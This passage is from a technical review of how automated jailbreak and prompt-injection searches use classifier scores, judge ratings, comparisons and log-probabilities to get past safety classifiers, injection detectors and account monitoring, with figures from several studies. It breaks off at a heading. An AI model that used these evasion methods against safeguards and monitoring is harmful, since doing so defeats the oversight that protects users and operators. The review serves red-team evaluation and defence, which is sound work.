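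*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured how often attacks evaded the company's own classifiers and how much accuracy the model lost under each attack on harmless biology and science questions. For one strong attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evasion and accuracy looked unrelated: when its texts were grouped by classifier score, the loss of accuracy was about the same in every group. The results were more mixed across different attacks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, and the model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. Some complex attacks evaded them 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. Most of the other attacks hardly ever evaded them, whatever their effect on accuracy. A search guided only by evasion could have ended up with any of the successful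 kinds of attack, including those that greatly reduce accuracy.

The third way to combine the scores is to treat the threshold as a condition. Earlier attacks on image classifiers used this method. The attacker alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it while a separate detector still rates it as normal. The standard approach minimised a weighted sum, *f* + λ*g*, with *f* for the classifier and *g* for the detector. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that if λ is too big, the attack may over-optimise the detection term, as the sum does with candidate A. The paper's improved attack reduces the detector's score only while the classifier is wrong, and otherwise works on fooling the classifier. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, also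 chose between the two goals at each step, and adjusted the steps so that progress on one interfered less with the other. Their attack cut the accuracy of four published defences to 0% without triggering the detectors at all.

A text search can't adjust its steps as precisely, but it can use the same rule to rank candidates. It ranks blocked candidates by how close their detector scores are to the threshold, and passing candidates only by task probability. Suppose two passing candidates have detector scores of 0.45 and 0.02 and task probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The threshold rule picks the first, while adding "safe" probability to task probability picks the second (1.08 against 0.85) because the sum rewards a margin the candidate doesn't need. Some margin is useful if the surrounding text changes or the threshold is uncertain. The search also has to keep a few blocked candidates in the pool.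 Otherwise, an effective attack that scores 0.51 can be dropped in favor of harmless invitations that pass, before the search can improve it.

### Four detectors on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues tested the joint requirement on four detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small fine-tuned classifiers, and Model Armor is proprietary. After each candidate, the search received the detector's confidence score, whether the detector flagged the candidate, and feedback on what the assistant did. The paper gives no formula for combining these signals. The language model that produced the search's 1-to-10 ratings probably weighed them.

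The main text reports attack success rates above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, and 71% against PIGuard. The appendix lists exactly 90% for two of those three, but the difference is trivial with about 80 test cases.

Nasr and colleagues also say that the detectors have higher false-positive rates than other defences, but the table they cite instead shows the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completed. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false positives directly. He ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attack and no language model, and counted how many of the 339 known-harmless outputs each detector flagged. He did not test Model Armor.

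| Detector | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, three other models | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmless outputs flagged (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75–100% | 13 | 74% | – |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75–99% | 21 | 72% | 0.6% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81–94% | 30 | 39% | 30.1% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56–82% | 22 | 59% | – |
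| PIGuard | 71% | 49–64% | 46 | 39% | 29.5% |

The headline figures are for Gemini as the assistant. With GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 56% of the time against Model Armor and 49% against PIGuard, but GPT-5 Mini resisted a quarter of the attacks even without a detector.

PIGuard's better result came with many false alarms. According to Liu, these would stop 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks if a flag stops the task. PIGuard even flagged a plain confirmation that a password had been updated, scoring it 1.00. Over-blocking can't fully explain the better result, though, because Protect AI's detector flagged just as many harmless outputs and still let through 90% of the attacks.

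Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the detectors' small signs of robustness would survive a threshold with a tolerable false-positive rate. Liu's results suggest that PIGuard's would not. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's stock injections, which no search had tuned against it. On BIPIA, another benchmark, it caught 95.1% at the same false-positive rate. Liu traced the difference to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. A detector's score seems largely to measure how closely a text resembles the attacks in its training set, which may also be why the search could lower the score without weakening the attack. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector couldn't flag those without also flagging a lot of ordinary mail.

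A low false positive rate didn't make detectors resistant to the search either. At the 1% setting, PromptGuard caught 69.4% of the stock injections, by far the most of the three detectors that both Liu and Nasr's team tested, but attacks succeeded against it most often in Nasr's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies probably used different thresholds.

### Confidence values compared with a bare flag

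Nasr and colleagues report no run in which the search received the flag without the confidence value, so we can't tell from their results how much the confidence value helped. On Gemini it had little time to help, because half of the successful searches against PromptGuard or Model Armor needed 22 queries or fewer, as the table shows. Participants in the human competition also produced hundreds of successful attacks on detectors, presumably without seeing detector scores, since they didn't know that a defence might be present.

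*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing searches with and without a guard's score. Kanwat trained a small open guard model to resist one type of attack, which cut the success rate of new attacks of that type from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. Kanwat then ran two adaptive tests on 50 harmful requests. A search guided by the guard's score got 47 of them past the guard, using at most 300 calls per request. A program that worked through a fixed list of nearly 700 candidates, without using the score to choose the next one, got 4 past it.

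The confidence value may not account for all of this large advantage, because the two tests also drew on different material. Every winning candidate in the guided search contained text from a stock of 500 ordinary user prompts that the other program didn't have. In a control, the guided search added only ordinary harmless text to the requests and got 26 of the 50 past the guard. Its first candidates, drawn before it had received any score, worked for only 6% of requests. But with up to 300 tries per request, a search that drew from the same stock at random and checked only the flag might have got many of those 26 through too. A clean test would give both searches the same stock and the same number of calls, and hide the score from one of them.

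Kanwat also measured only whether a request got past the guard and didn't check whether a model behind it would have answered. The results therefore cover only the first step for a search that has to achieve both.

An attacker does not need the classifier's confidence value. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged an input, and this attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time. The benefit of withholding the value therefore depends on how much more effort an attack takes without it, which a later section examines.

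## Can a judge model's ratings or comparisons guide the search?

An evaluator can use a judge model's ratings as the score by giving the judge the candidate, the reply and a *scoring template*, which is instructions that define each rating. For the chatbot that must not describe kettles, a 1-to-10 template might assign 1 to a refusal or an off-topic reply, 4 to vague remarks about kitchenware, 7 to a partial description and 10 to a full one. A reply that starts to describe a kettle and breaks off fails the success test, but it might get a 5, which is more than a refusal would get.

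Judge ratings did slightly better than pass/fail scores in the experiments that tried both, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Asking the judge which of two candidates is better can work where ratings fail, but it has other problems.

### Ratings and written feedback

A rating alone doesn't show why a candidate failed. Suppose two candidates both get a 3. The chatbot recognised the forbidden subject in the first and changed the topic, but it misread the second and gave an unrelated answer. The second needs clearer wording, which wouldn't help the first. A language model that writes new candidates can tell the two failures apart if it reads the replies or a critic's comments, but not if it sees only the ratings.

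In terms of Price's equation, a rating affects selection, whereas written feedback mainly affects transmission, which is the change from a candidate to its variations. Written feedback can therefore help even when every candidate has the same rating.

Nasr and colleagues used a separate critic model to guide their search-based attack. They count as a score any feedback that the attacker can observe by querying the system, including replies and the results of tool calls. The critic turns this feedback into a rating from 1 to 10, and the model that writes new candidates sees both the rating and the text feedback. The team reports no run without the critic, so it is unclear how much the rating helped beyond the text alone.

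Attackers can't always see the defended model's replies. Someone who plants a line in a calendar invitation doesn't normally get to read the assistant's summary, and Chen and colleagues consider access to the full output a stronger assumption than indirect injection allows. The feedback model in their attack takes the attacker's goal, the user's task and two candidate texts, and predicts which text is more likely to work, without access to the defended model's response to either. The team adjusts the weight of this prediction during training so that it guides the attacker early on but doesn't outweigh real successes once there are some.

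Written feedback also has to make sense to the model that receives it. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns training on ordinary tasks, includes a prompt that has a judge compare a reply with a better one, then criticise the weaker reply as if it were the only one. The model that uses the criticism sees only the weaker reply, so it could not interpret a comment such as "less detailed than B".

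### Three scoring templates compared

*Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2025; revised April 2026) provides the most direct test of rating scales. Its attack, AMIS, puts ten stock openings before each request and keeps the five prompts with the highest ratings. In every round, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes five new prompts based on the current best five. GPT-4o mini rates the replies and also applies the success test.

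The team ran 25 rounds with each of three templates on 50 AdvBench requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. The 95% intervals in the table use Wilson's formula for a proportion. The last column is the StrongREJECT score, which measures how specific and convincing the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring template | Successes | Attack success rate | 95% interval | StrongREJECT score |
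|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (0 or 1) | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% | 0.41 |
| 0 to 5 | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54–79% | 0.17 |
| 1 to 10 | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74–93% | 0.28 |

The 1-to-10 template succeeded on only three more requests than the binary one, and their intervals overlap for most of their length. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and a paired test would be more sensitive because all three templates were tested on the same requests. But even if the 1-to-10 template succeeded on every request that the binary one did, plus three more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, well above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The nine-request gap between the 1-to-10 and 0-to-5 templates is more likely to be real.

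*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* also reports a six-point advantage for a judge's rating over a pass/fail reward in its reinforcement-learning experiment on Qwen3-8B. Two small gaps in the same direction are better evidence than one, but still weak. On reply quality, however, the binary template did best of the three in Koo's test.

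### Why binary held up and a finer scale did not

The binary template's scores gave the search little guidance at first. The ten stock openings succeeded on only 2 of the 50 requests, so for the other 48 every starting candidate scored zero. The prompt that Koo and colleagues print in their appendix shows the attacking model its five best prompts with their scores and some general advice, but no replies. Learning from the replies instead of the scores therefore cannot explain the template's good result.

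A likelier explanation is the number of tries. Twenty-five rounds of five new prompts make 125 tries per request, and only one has to succeed. If each try had a 1.3% chance of success, a search with no guidance would succeed on about 80% of requests, and a 1.6% chance would raise that to about 87%. These figures are rough because real requests differ in difficulty, but they suggest that the ratings need not have contributed much. The binary template was also identical to the success test, so it could never rate a failure above a success.

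Koo and colleagues don't explain why the 0-to-5 template did worse. It differs from the others in its wording and in what it rewards, so the result can't be attributed to the number of steps on its scale. The template comes from StrongREJECT, yet the search that used it ended with the lowest StrongREJECT score. The search evidently failed to raise the rating it was following, rather than raising the wrong rating.

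One possible cause is a mismatch between scoring scales. The attacking model's prompt gives a 1-to-10 scale, and if the team left that line unchanged for the 0-to-5 template, a top score of 5 would have looked mediocre.

Another experiment changed only the range of the judge's scale. The full AMIS method succeeded 88% of the time with a 1-to-10 scale, 82% with a 1-to-5 scale and 72% with a 1-to-100 scale. A short scale can therefore work fairly well. Koo and colleagues attribute the 1-to-100 scale's lower success rate to noise. A judge that can't reliably tell a 61 from a 64 still has to give one of them, and the search then counts the difference as progress.

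The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of template. The success rate was 88% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, 84% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 72% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Haiku as the attacking model, the success rate was only 8%, which Koo and colleagues attribute to safety-trained models refusing to write harmful prompts. Haiku's result as a judge suggests that a model that refuses to write attacks can still rate them.

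### Matching ratings to outcomes

AMIS also rewrites its scoring template as it goes. After each batch of rounds, it compares every rating with the success test's verdict on the same reply:

α = 100 × (1 − |*s* − *s**| / Δ)

Here *s* is the rating, Δ is the width of the scale (9 for a scale from 1 to 10), and *s** is the ideal rating (10 for a success and 1 for a failure). The template's *alignment score* is the average of α over the replies. A failure rated 1 contributes 100, a failure rated 5.5 contributes 50, and a success rated 8 contributes about 78. A language model then reads the earlier templates with their alignment scores and writes a new one meant to score higher.

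Rewriting the template improved the quality of the replies more clearly than it raised the attack success rate. The StrongREJECT score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, while the success rate rose from 86% to 88%, which is one more request out of 50. In a longer search, the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.59 to 0.73 and the success rate from 92% to 96%.

These gains are smaller than the effect of changing the success test. When Koo and colleagues graded the results with a HarmBench prompt that the search had never used, the success rate fell from 88% to 72%. Part of the drop may be due to HarmBench's prompt being stricter, since one rival attack's success rate also fell, by 14 points.

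The formula is a flawed measure of how well a judge can guide a search. A template scores 100 only if it rates every failure 1, which reduces its ratings to pass/fail again. Suppose 95 of 100 replies are failures. A judge that rates all 100 replies 1 gets an alignment score of 95, although its constant ratings couldn't guide a search. A judge whose ratings average 3 for failures and 9 for successes could guide one, but it gets only about 78.

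AMIS doesn't seem to have this problem. Over ten rewrites, the alignment of successes rose steadily, while the alignment of failures hardly moved after the first. AUROC would be a safer measure, since it gives a constant judge only 0.5. But a search that hasn't yet succeeded depends on the judge ranking failures in a useful order, and AUROC only measures how well the judge ranks successes above failures.

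A judge can try to predict that order directly. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) studied audits in which an auditor model holds long conversations with a target model to test for a behavior such as encouraging a user's delusions. At each turn the search has eight possible continuations and keeps four. In one version, Claude Opus 4.8 reads each conversation and forecasts how strongly the behavior will appear in the coming turns, and the search ranks by the median of three forecasts. A conversation with no misbehavior yet can therefore outrank one with a minor lapse that the judge doesn't expect to lead to more. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the finished audits.

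The experiment also included a version that kept four continuations at random. On all three sizes of the Gemma 3 model, this version reached a higher average peak score than a standard audit that used as many tokens, so continuing several conversations evidently helps by itself. An evaluator who adds a judge and a wider search at the same time needs a random-choice control like this one to separate their effects.

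### Asking which candidate is better

*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces ratings with comparisons. Its search randomly changes part of a candidate, shows the old and new versions to the defended model, and asks which is closer to the goal. If the model picks the new version, the search continues from there. The attack needs no separate judge because the defended model makes the comparisons.

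To see why ratings fail, the team used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision model whose logits they could read. An attack gradually altered a photograph of a dog, and at each step the team asked the model to rate its confidence that the picture contained a dog, from 1 to 100. Nearly every answer was 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements didn't show up in the ratings, much as they didn't show up in the detector's displayed score of 0.999.

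The team then asked the model which of two pictures was less likely to contain a dog. On average, the answers tracked the true difference in logits. When the model wrongly chose the new picture, the two logits were nearly equal. It more often erred by rejecting a real improvement, which wastes a query but doesn't send the search in the wrong direction. The team tested only one model, and only on pictures, so the accuracy of comparisons between texts is less certain.

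For text, Zhang and colleagues report how often the attacks succeeded. The prompt-injection test had 56 cases, in which planted text was meant to make an assistant take an action such as sending an email.

| Model, prompt injection | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
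| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

The methods' results differed by one case on the two GPT models, but comparisons were 14 points ahead on Llama. Comparisons also worked on the Claude models, which don't reveal log-probabilities.

The jailbreak test used 50 AdvBench requests and at most 200 queries for each.

| Model, jailbreaks | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons | Mean queries with comparisons |
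|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

(The paper's text claims at least 98% for all models, but its own table has 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.)

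The gap on GPT-4.1 mini, 56% against 98%, is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the model towards an agreeing word such as "Sure" may trigger its defences, while a question about two prompts looks harmless. The targets also differed for GPT and Claude models, because the comparison method searched for signs that a refusal was less likely, whereas the log-probability method searched for a likelier "Sure". The AdvPrefix experiments showed that a likelier agreeing opening is often a poor guide to success, so the gap may have more to do with the choice of target than with the use of comparisons.

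The search took a mean of 4.9 queries, so the comparisons also had few chances to guide it. Because it began with strong hand-written prompts, a few random changes to them might have worked nearly as well without any comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report no such control. They did test the starting point on Claude Sonnet 3.5, where starting from random text instead lowered the success rate from 100% to 78% and raised the mean number of queries from 12.5 to 27.9.

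Comparisons usually did worse than log-probabilities on images, where the search makes up to 1,000 tiny changes. They succeeded 47% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compared with 83% for log-probabilities, and 51% of the time against GPT-4o mini, compared with 88%. Llama 3.2 90B was an exception, with comparisons succeeding 28% of the time and log-probabilities 11%. A comparison indicates which direction to move but not how far, and the effect of this missing information seems to accumulate over hundreds of small steps.

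Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at making comparisons. Success rates on the Qwen vision models fit this conclusion, rising from 5% on the smallest to 21% and then 47% on the largest. But Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks much better than Sonnet 3.5 did, which doesn't fit.

### Order effects, ties and refusals

The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, even after the team swapped the two. A bias like this can stop a search completely, because no new candidate ever wins if the search always lists the current one first. If the search always lists the new candidate first, every new candidate wins and the search moves at random.

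The usual remedy is to have the judge score each pair twice, once in each order. *Focal Reward* (2026), a paper on training with judge models, averages the two results so that a pure preference for first place cancels out. A stricter rule accepts a new candidate only if it wins in both orders. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time in each order, independently. Asking once accepts 70% of better candidates and 30% of worse ones. Requiring two wins accepts 49% and 9%, so the search accepts far fewer worse candidates, but it uses twice as many calls and rejects about half of the better ones.

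Two failed candidates can also be equally bad. If both get the same flat refusal, a judge that has to pick one is guessing. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets its judge answer "Similar" when it compares two replies. Chen and colleagues get a similar result from a forced choice by reading the probabilities that the feedback model gives to its two possible answers. A probability near 0.5 for the new candidate indicates a tie, and 0.9 indicates a clear preference for it. These values aren't comparable across rounds because each new candidate competes with the best one so far, so 0.6 means more against a strong opponent than against a weak one.

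The search then needs a rule for ties. Keeping the current candidate protects earlier progress from random drift, but moving to the new one lets the search explore when nothing nearby looks better, which may be the only way off a plateau.

Comparisons can also take many more judge calls than ratings. Rating eight candidates takes 8 calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Comparing each candidate with a single reference, as Chen's attack does, takes 8 calls, or 16 with both orders.

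Refusals are harder to handle. In Zhang's jailbreak tests, GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare the prompts, so the search received no signal. A separate judge might also refuse, or give an answer the software can't parse. *ACEA* (2026), a system that pits attacking models against defending ones, uses a conservative default score when it can't parse the judge's output, so one bad answer doesn't abort the test.

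A low default score keeps false successes out of the results, but it can mislead a search. A judge with safety training is presumably most likely to refuse when a reply is harmful. The best candidates would then get the lowest scores, and the search would discard them. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the score as missing and sending the reply to another judge or a person. *ACEA* also makes this problem less frequent by having software look for a piece of text that proves success, if the testers have specified one. A match decides the outcome without the judge.

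## Does hiding scores from outsiders make a defended model safer?

A company that runs a defended model as a service can return only the finished reply, or it can also return token probabilities and a classifier's confidence. Hiding these scores usually makes an attacker's search longer, and therefore more expensive and easier to notice. It doesn't remove the inputs that defeat the defence, so the benefit depends mostly on whether the company watches for long searches.

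### The case for hiding

When only pass or fail is visible, a search can't rank its failures by how close they came to succeeding. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the search needs 1/*p* tries on average, which is many when success is rare. Kanwat's guided search got far more requests past a guard than the program that didn't use the guard's score, although the two also used different material.

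Hiding log-probabilities also blocks the direct use of every attack that works by making a target string more likely. This only helps if the company keeps the model's weights private, because anyone who can download a model can compute all of its scores.

An attacker who can read replies can still score prompts, either by having a judge model rate the replies or by having the defended model itself compare two prompts. Hiding scores therefore helps most when a classifier blocks a request outright and returns no reply.

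### What the major services return in late 2026

OpenAI offers log-probabilities on some of its current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings that request them unless reasoning effort is "none", which means the model answers without working through the problem first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they return no log-probabilities.

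Even where log-probabilities are available, they give outsiders less information than is ideal for a target-string search. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the log-probability field covers the tokens the model wrote, so an evaluator can't paste "The kettle is blue" into the reply and read off its probability. Services can also list a few top alternatives to each token, which lets a search track the target's first token if it is listed. In the earlier kettle example, "The" had a probability of 0.001 after candidate A, and a token that unlikely may well be missing from the list, leaving no score for the candidates where one would be most useful.

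Google introduced log-probabilities and later withdrew them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. According to an error message quoted in a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support them, though the feature had worked until that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked whether this was a bug, and a reply on the forum said it was intended for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, and Google's API reference still lists a field for average log-probability, but the error message is consistent with the reply.

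Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for calling Claude models with OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty. It ignores most other unsupported settings too, without returning an error, so an evaluator who moves a search from OpenAI's models to Claude should check that it still receives log-probabilities.

These restrictions may have little to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI ties its restriction to reasoning, and the forum reply gives no reason. They also inconvenience ordinary developers. The person who reported the Gemini error, for instance, seems to have been using the model as a classifier.

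Classifier confidence is easier to get. OpenAI offers a moderation model that gives text a confidence value from 0 to 1 in each of several categories of harm. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as free, with a rate limit. The categories include harassment, violence and illicit advice, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. OpenAI doesn't say that the checks guarding its own models use these values, so the values may not reliably predict what those checks will block. But if a developer uses the moderation model as a product's filter, anyone can look up the filter's confidence, even if the product shows only a refusal.

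| Models | Log-probabilities | Classifier output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Confidence per category, from a separate moderation model |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | The same |
| Gemini 3.X | No, according to the forum reply | Safety rating per category |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | None listed |

### Masked gradients in image classifiers

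Research on image classifiers gives a reason to distrust defences that only make the score harder to use. In the standard attack, the attacker uses the gradient to change a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. Some defences happened to make the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. But the pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

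This effect is called *gradient masking*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on masked gradients and had seemed robust against the usual attacks, but new attacks designed for each type of masking got round it.

Hiding a score differs slightly from masking, which misled the researchers who were testing the defences. A company that leaves log-probabilities out of its replies knows it has done so and can still use them internally. In both cases, the attacker loses a way of finding successful inputs, but those inputs still exist.

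### Why pass/fail attacks worked on images

Hiding the confidence values as well didn't protect image classifiers. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's final label, and applied it to two commercial classifiers from Clarifai. The attack starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it look more like the original while keeping the label wrong.

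A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a classifier labels one photograph "kettle" and another "teapot", and the attacker wants a picture that looks like the kettle but gets the label "teapot". The teapot photograph is already a success of sorts, though a useless one. The attacker blends the two photographs half and half and asks for a label. If the answer is "teapot", the next blend contains more kettle, and if it is "kettle", the next one contains less. Each answer halves the range in which the label can change, so ten queries find the point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the photographs. (The published attack takes many small random steps instead, which lets it approach the original from other directions as well.)

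The attacker in this example can calculate a graded score, the distance to the original picture, without querying the classifier. The attacker needs the binary oracle only to check whether the latest picture still fools the classifier. Near the boundary, yes and no are about equally likely, so each answer gives close to one bit of information, far more than in a search where nearly every try fails.

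Text has no ready-made equivalent. A jailbreak search doesn't start from a successful prompt, because the attacker is still looking for one. Distance from some original wording isn't much help either, since the attacker wants a particular reply and doesn't care how the prompt looks. Participants in Nasr's competition who shortened their winning texts did have a graded score, the number of tokens, but only after they had found a text that worked.

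Hiding scores should therefore slow attacks on language models more than it slowed attacks on image classifiers, but it doesn't stop them. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that flag-or-no-flag feedback was enough to defeat two deployed classifiers, though this took hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered many flags.

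### Longer searches leave a trail

For a defender, the number of flagged queries matters more than their price. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 flagged queries with a score and 200,000 without one, and each query costs a tenth of a cent. Hiding the score raises the attacker's bill from $1 to $200, which wouldn't deter anyone serious. If the company also blocks every account at its tenth flag, hiding the score raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from 100 to 20,000, which is a real obstacle.

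The institute avoided that obstacle by running its test on accounts exempt from bans. Its researchers expect repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, and they recommend monitoring batches of queries as well as individual ones. It is unknown how well their attack would work against such monitoring.

The idea of detecting an attacker's search also comes from work on images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this instead of judging each picture separately. A *stateful* defence stores recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to them, because a search usually sends long runs of nearly identical pictures.

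Later results are mixed. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found four such systems highly vulnerable to attackers who adapted to the monitoring. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a stricter detector and reports that the same adaptive attack beat it only by adding so much noise that the pictures were no longer useful as attacks. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would face the same problem, which is a broad claim to base on its own tests. The argument also applies poorly to text, because a jailbreak prompt, unlike an adversarial picture, doesn't have to look normal unless the defence also filters odd-looking text.

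Similarity between prompts may be a weaker signal for text in general. A program that changes one token at a time sends near-copies, but a language model that writes whole new prompts need not. Many ordinary applications also paste every customer's question into the same long template, so near-copies are normal traffic. Counting how often the classifier flags an account's prompts avoids both problems, but it misses any attempt the classifier doesn't flag.

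### False alarms

Stricter monitoring catches more searches but also flags more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of similarity detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. It notes that designers had mostly picked the similarity measure and the threshold by hand. *AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes another detector for images, describes the trade-off between detection and false alarms in existing methods as poor.

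Counting flags over many queries can make it much easier to stop attackers without blocking innocent users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary query in 1,000, and each of a million users sends 1,000 queries a month. If a single flag led to a block, about 632,000 innocent users would lose access every month. A limit of five flags would block about 3,600 of them, and a limit of ten would most likely block nobody. An attacker who needs 200,000 flagged queries would still reach the limit of ten long before finishing.

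This calculation assumes that false flags fall on users at random, but a toxicologist's legitimate questions look more suspicious than a cook's. If the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the toxicologist's 1,000 queries in a month, the toxicologist has a 54% chance of reaching ten flags. The people a monitoring system blocks by mistake will often have a professional reason to ask.

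OpenAI already monitors activity across queries. It describes a system for GPT-5 that sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifiers are optional, and the developer has to stop a blocked person from opening another account. OpenAI may also temporarily limit access to its cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

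OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate in its GPT-5 guide, but mistakes are clearly hard on the person affected, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. It says that feedback on a single response doesn't immediately remove checks on the whole account, and that users should contact support if the checks keep blocking clearly harmless requests.

Monitoring also works only if the attacker's search lasts long enough to be noticed. If each try succeeds with probability 0.05, an attacker has a 40% chance of success before the tenth flag, compared with 1% if the probability is 0.001. A defence that can be broken as quickly as PromptGuard was in Nasr's experiment gains little from hidden scores or monitoring.

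### What evaluators need

An ordinary user rarely needs more than the reply or a plain refusal. An evaluator working for the company, or with its permission, should get everything the company can provide: log-probabilities, the classifier's logit, and a record of which check blocked each candidate. They also need an account that monitoring won't shut down during the test.

Without the scores, a search can easily fail because it is too short. The evaluator would then report zero successes against a defence that an attacker with a larger query budget could beat. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* warns that weak attack algorithms can give defenders false confidence in this way.

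An evaluator learns more from running the search both with and without the scores than from either test alone. Suppose the attack succeeds in 60% of cases with scores and 4% without, on the same query budget. The 4% is the success rate for an outsider with that budget and method. The 60% shows that the weakness exists, and that the defence depends on outsiders not finding a better method or a substitute for the score. A company that publishes only the 4% repeats the mistake of the researchers who trusted masked gradients, which made attacks harder to find without removing the weakness.

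Sometimes the search with more information does worse. For image models, *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it a strong sign of masking when attacks without access to the model's internals succeed and attacks with full access fail. Similarly, in Zhang's jailbreak test on GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons did much better than log-probabilities. An evaluator who had tried only the log-probabilities would have thought the model much safer than it was.

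A defence can show none of the five warning signs on a common checklist for masked gradients and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that these signs don't cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

Exempt accounts leave the defended model's monitoring untested. An evaluator can test it by running the same search on ordinary accounts with enforcement switched on and counting how many queries get through before the company blocks the accounts.

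## How should an evaluator choose a score and check the result?

An evaluator with full access can compute several scores for every candidate, and the scores will often disagree about which failure came closest. A short trial before the main search helps to show which one to follow:

1. Write down what counts as a success.
2. Collect a varied set of candidates from a few short searches.
3. Send each candidate many times and record how often it succeeds.
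4. Compute every score for every candidate, and check how well each score ranks them by success rate.

### Defining success

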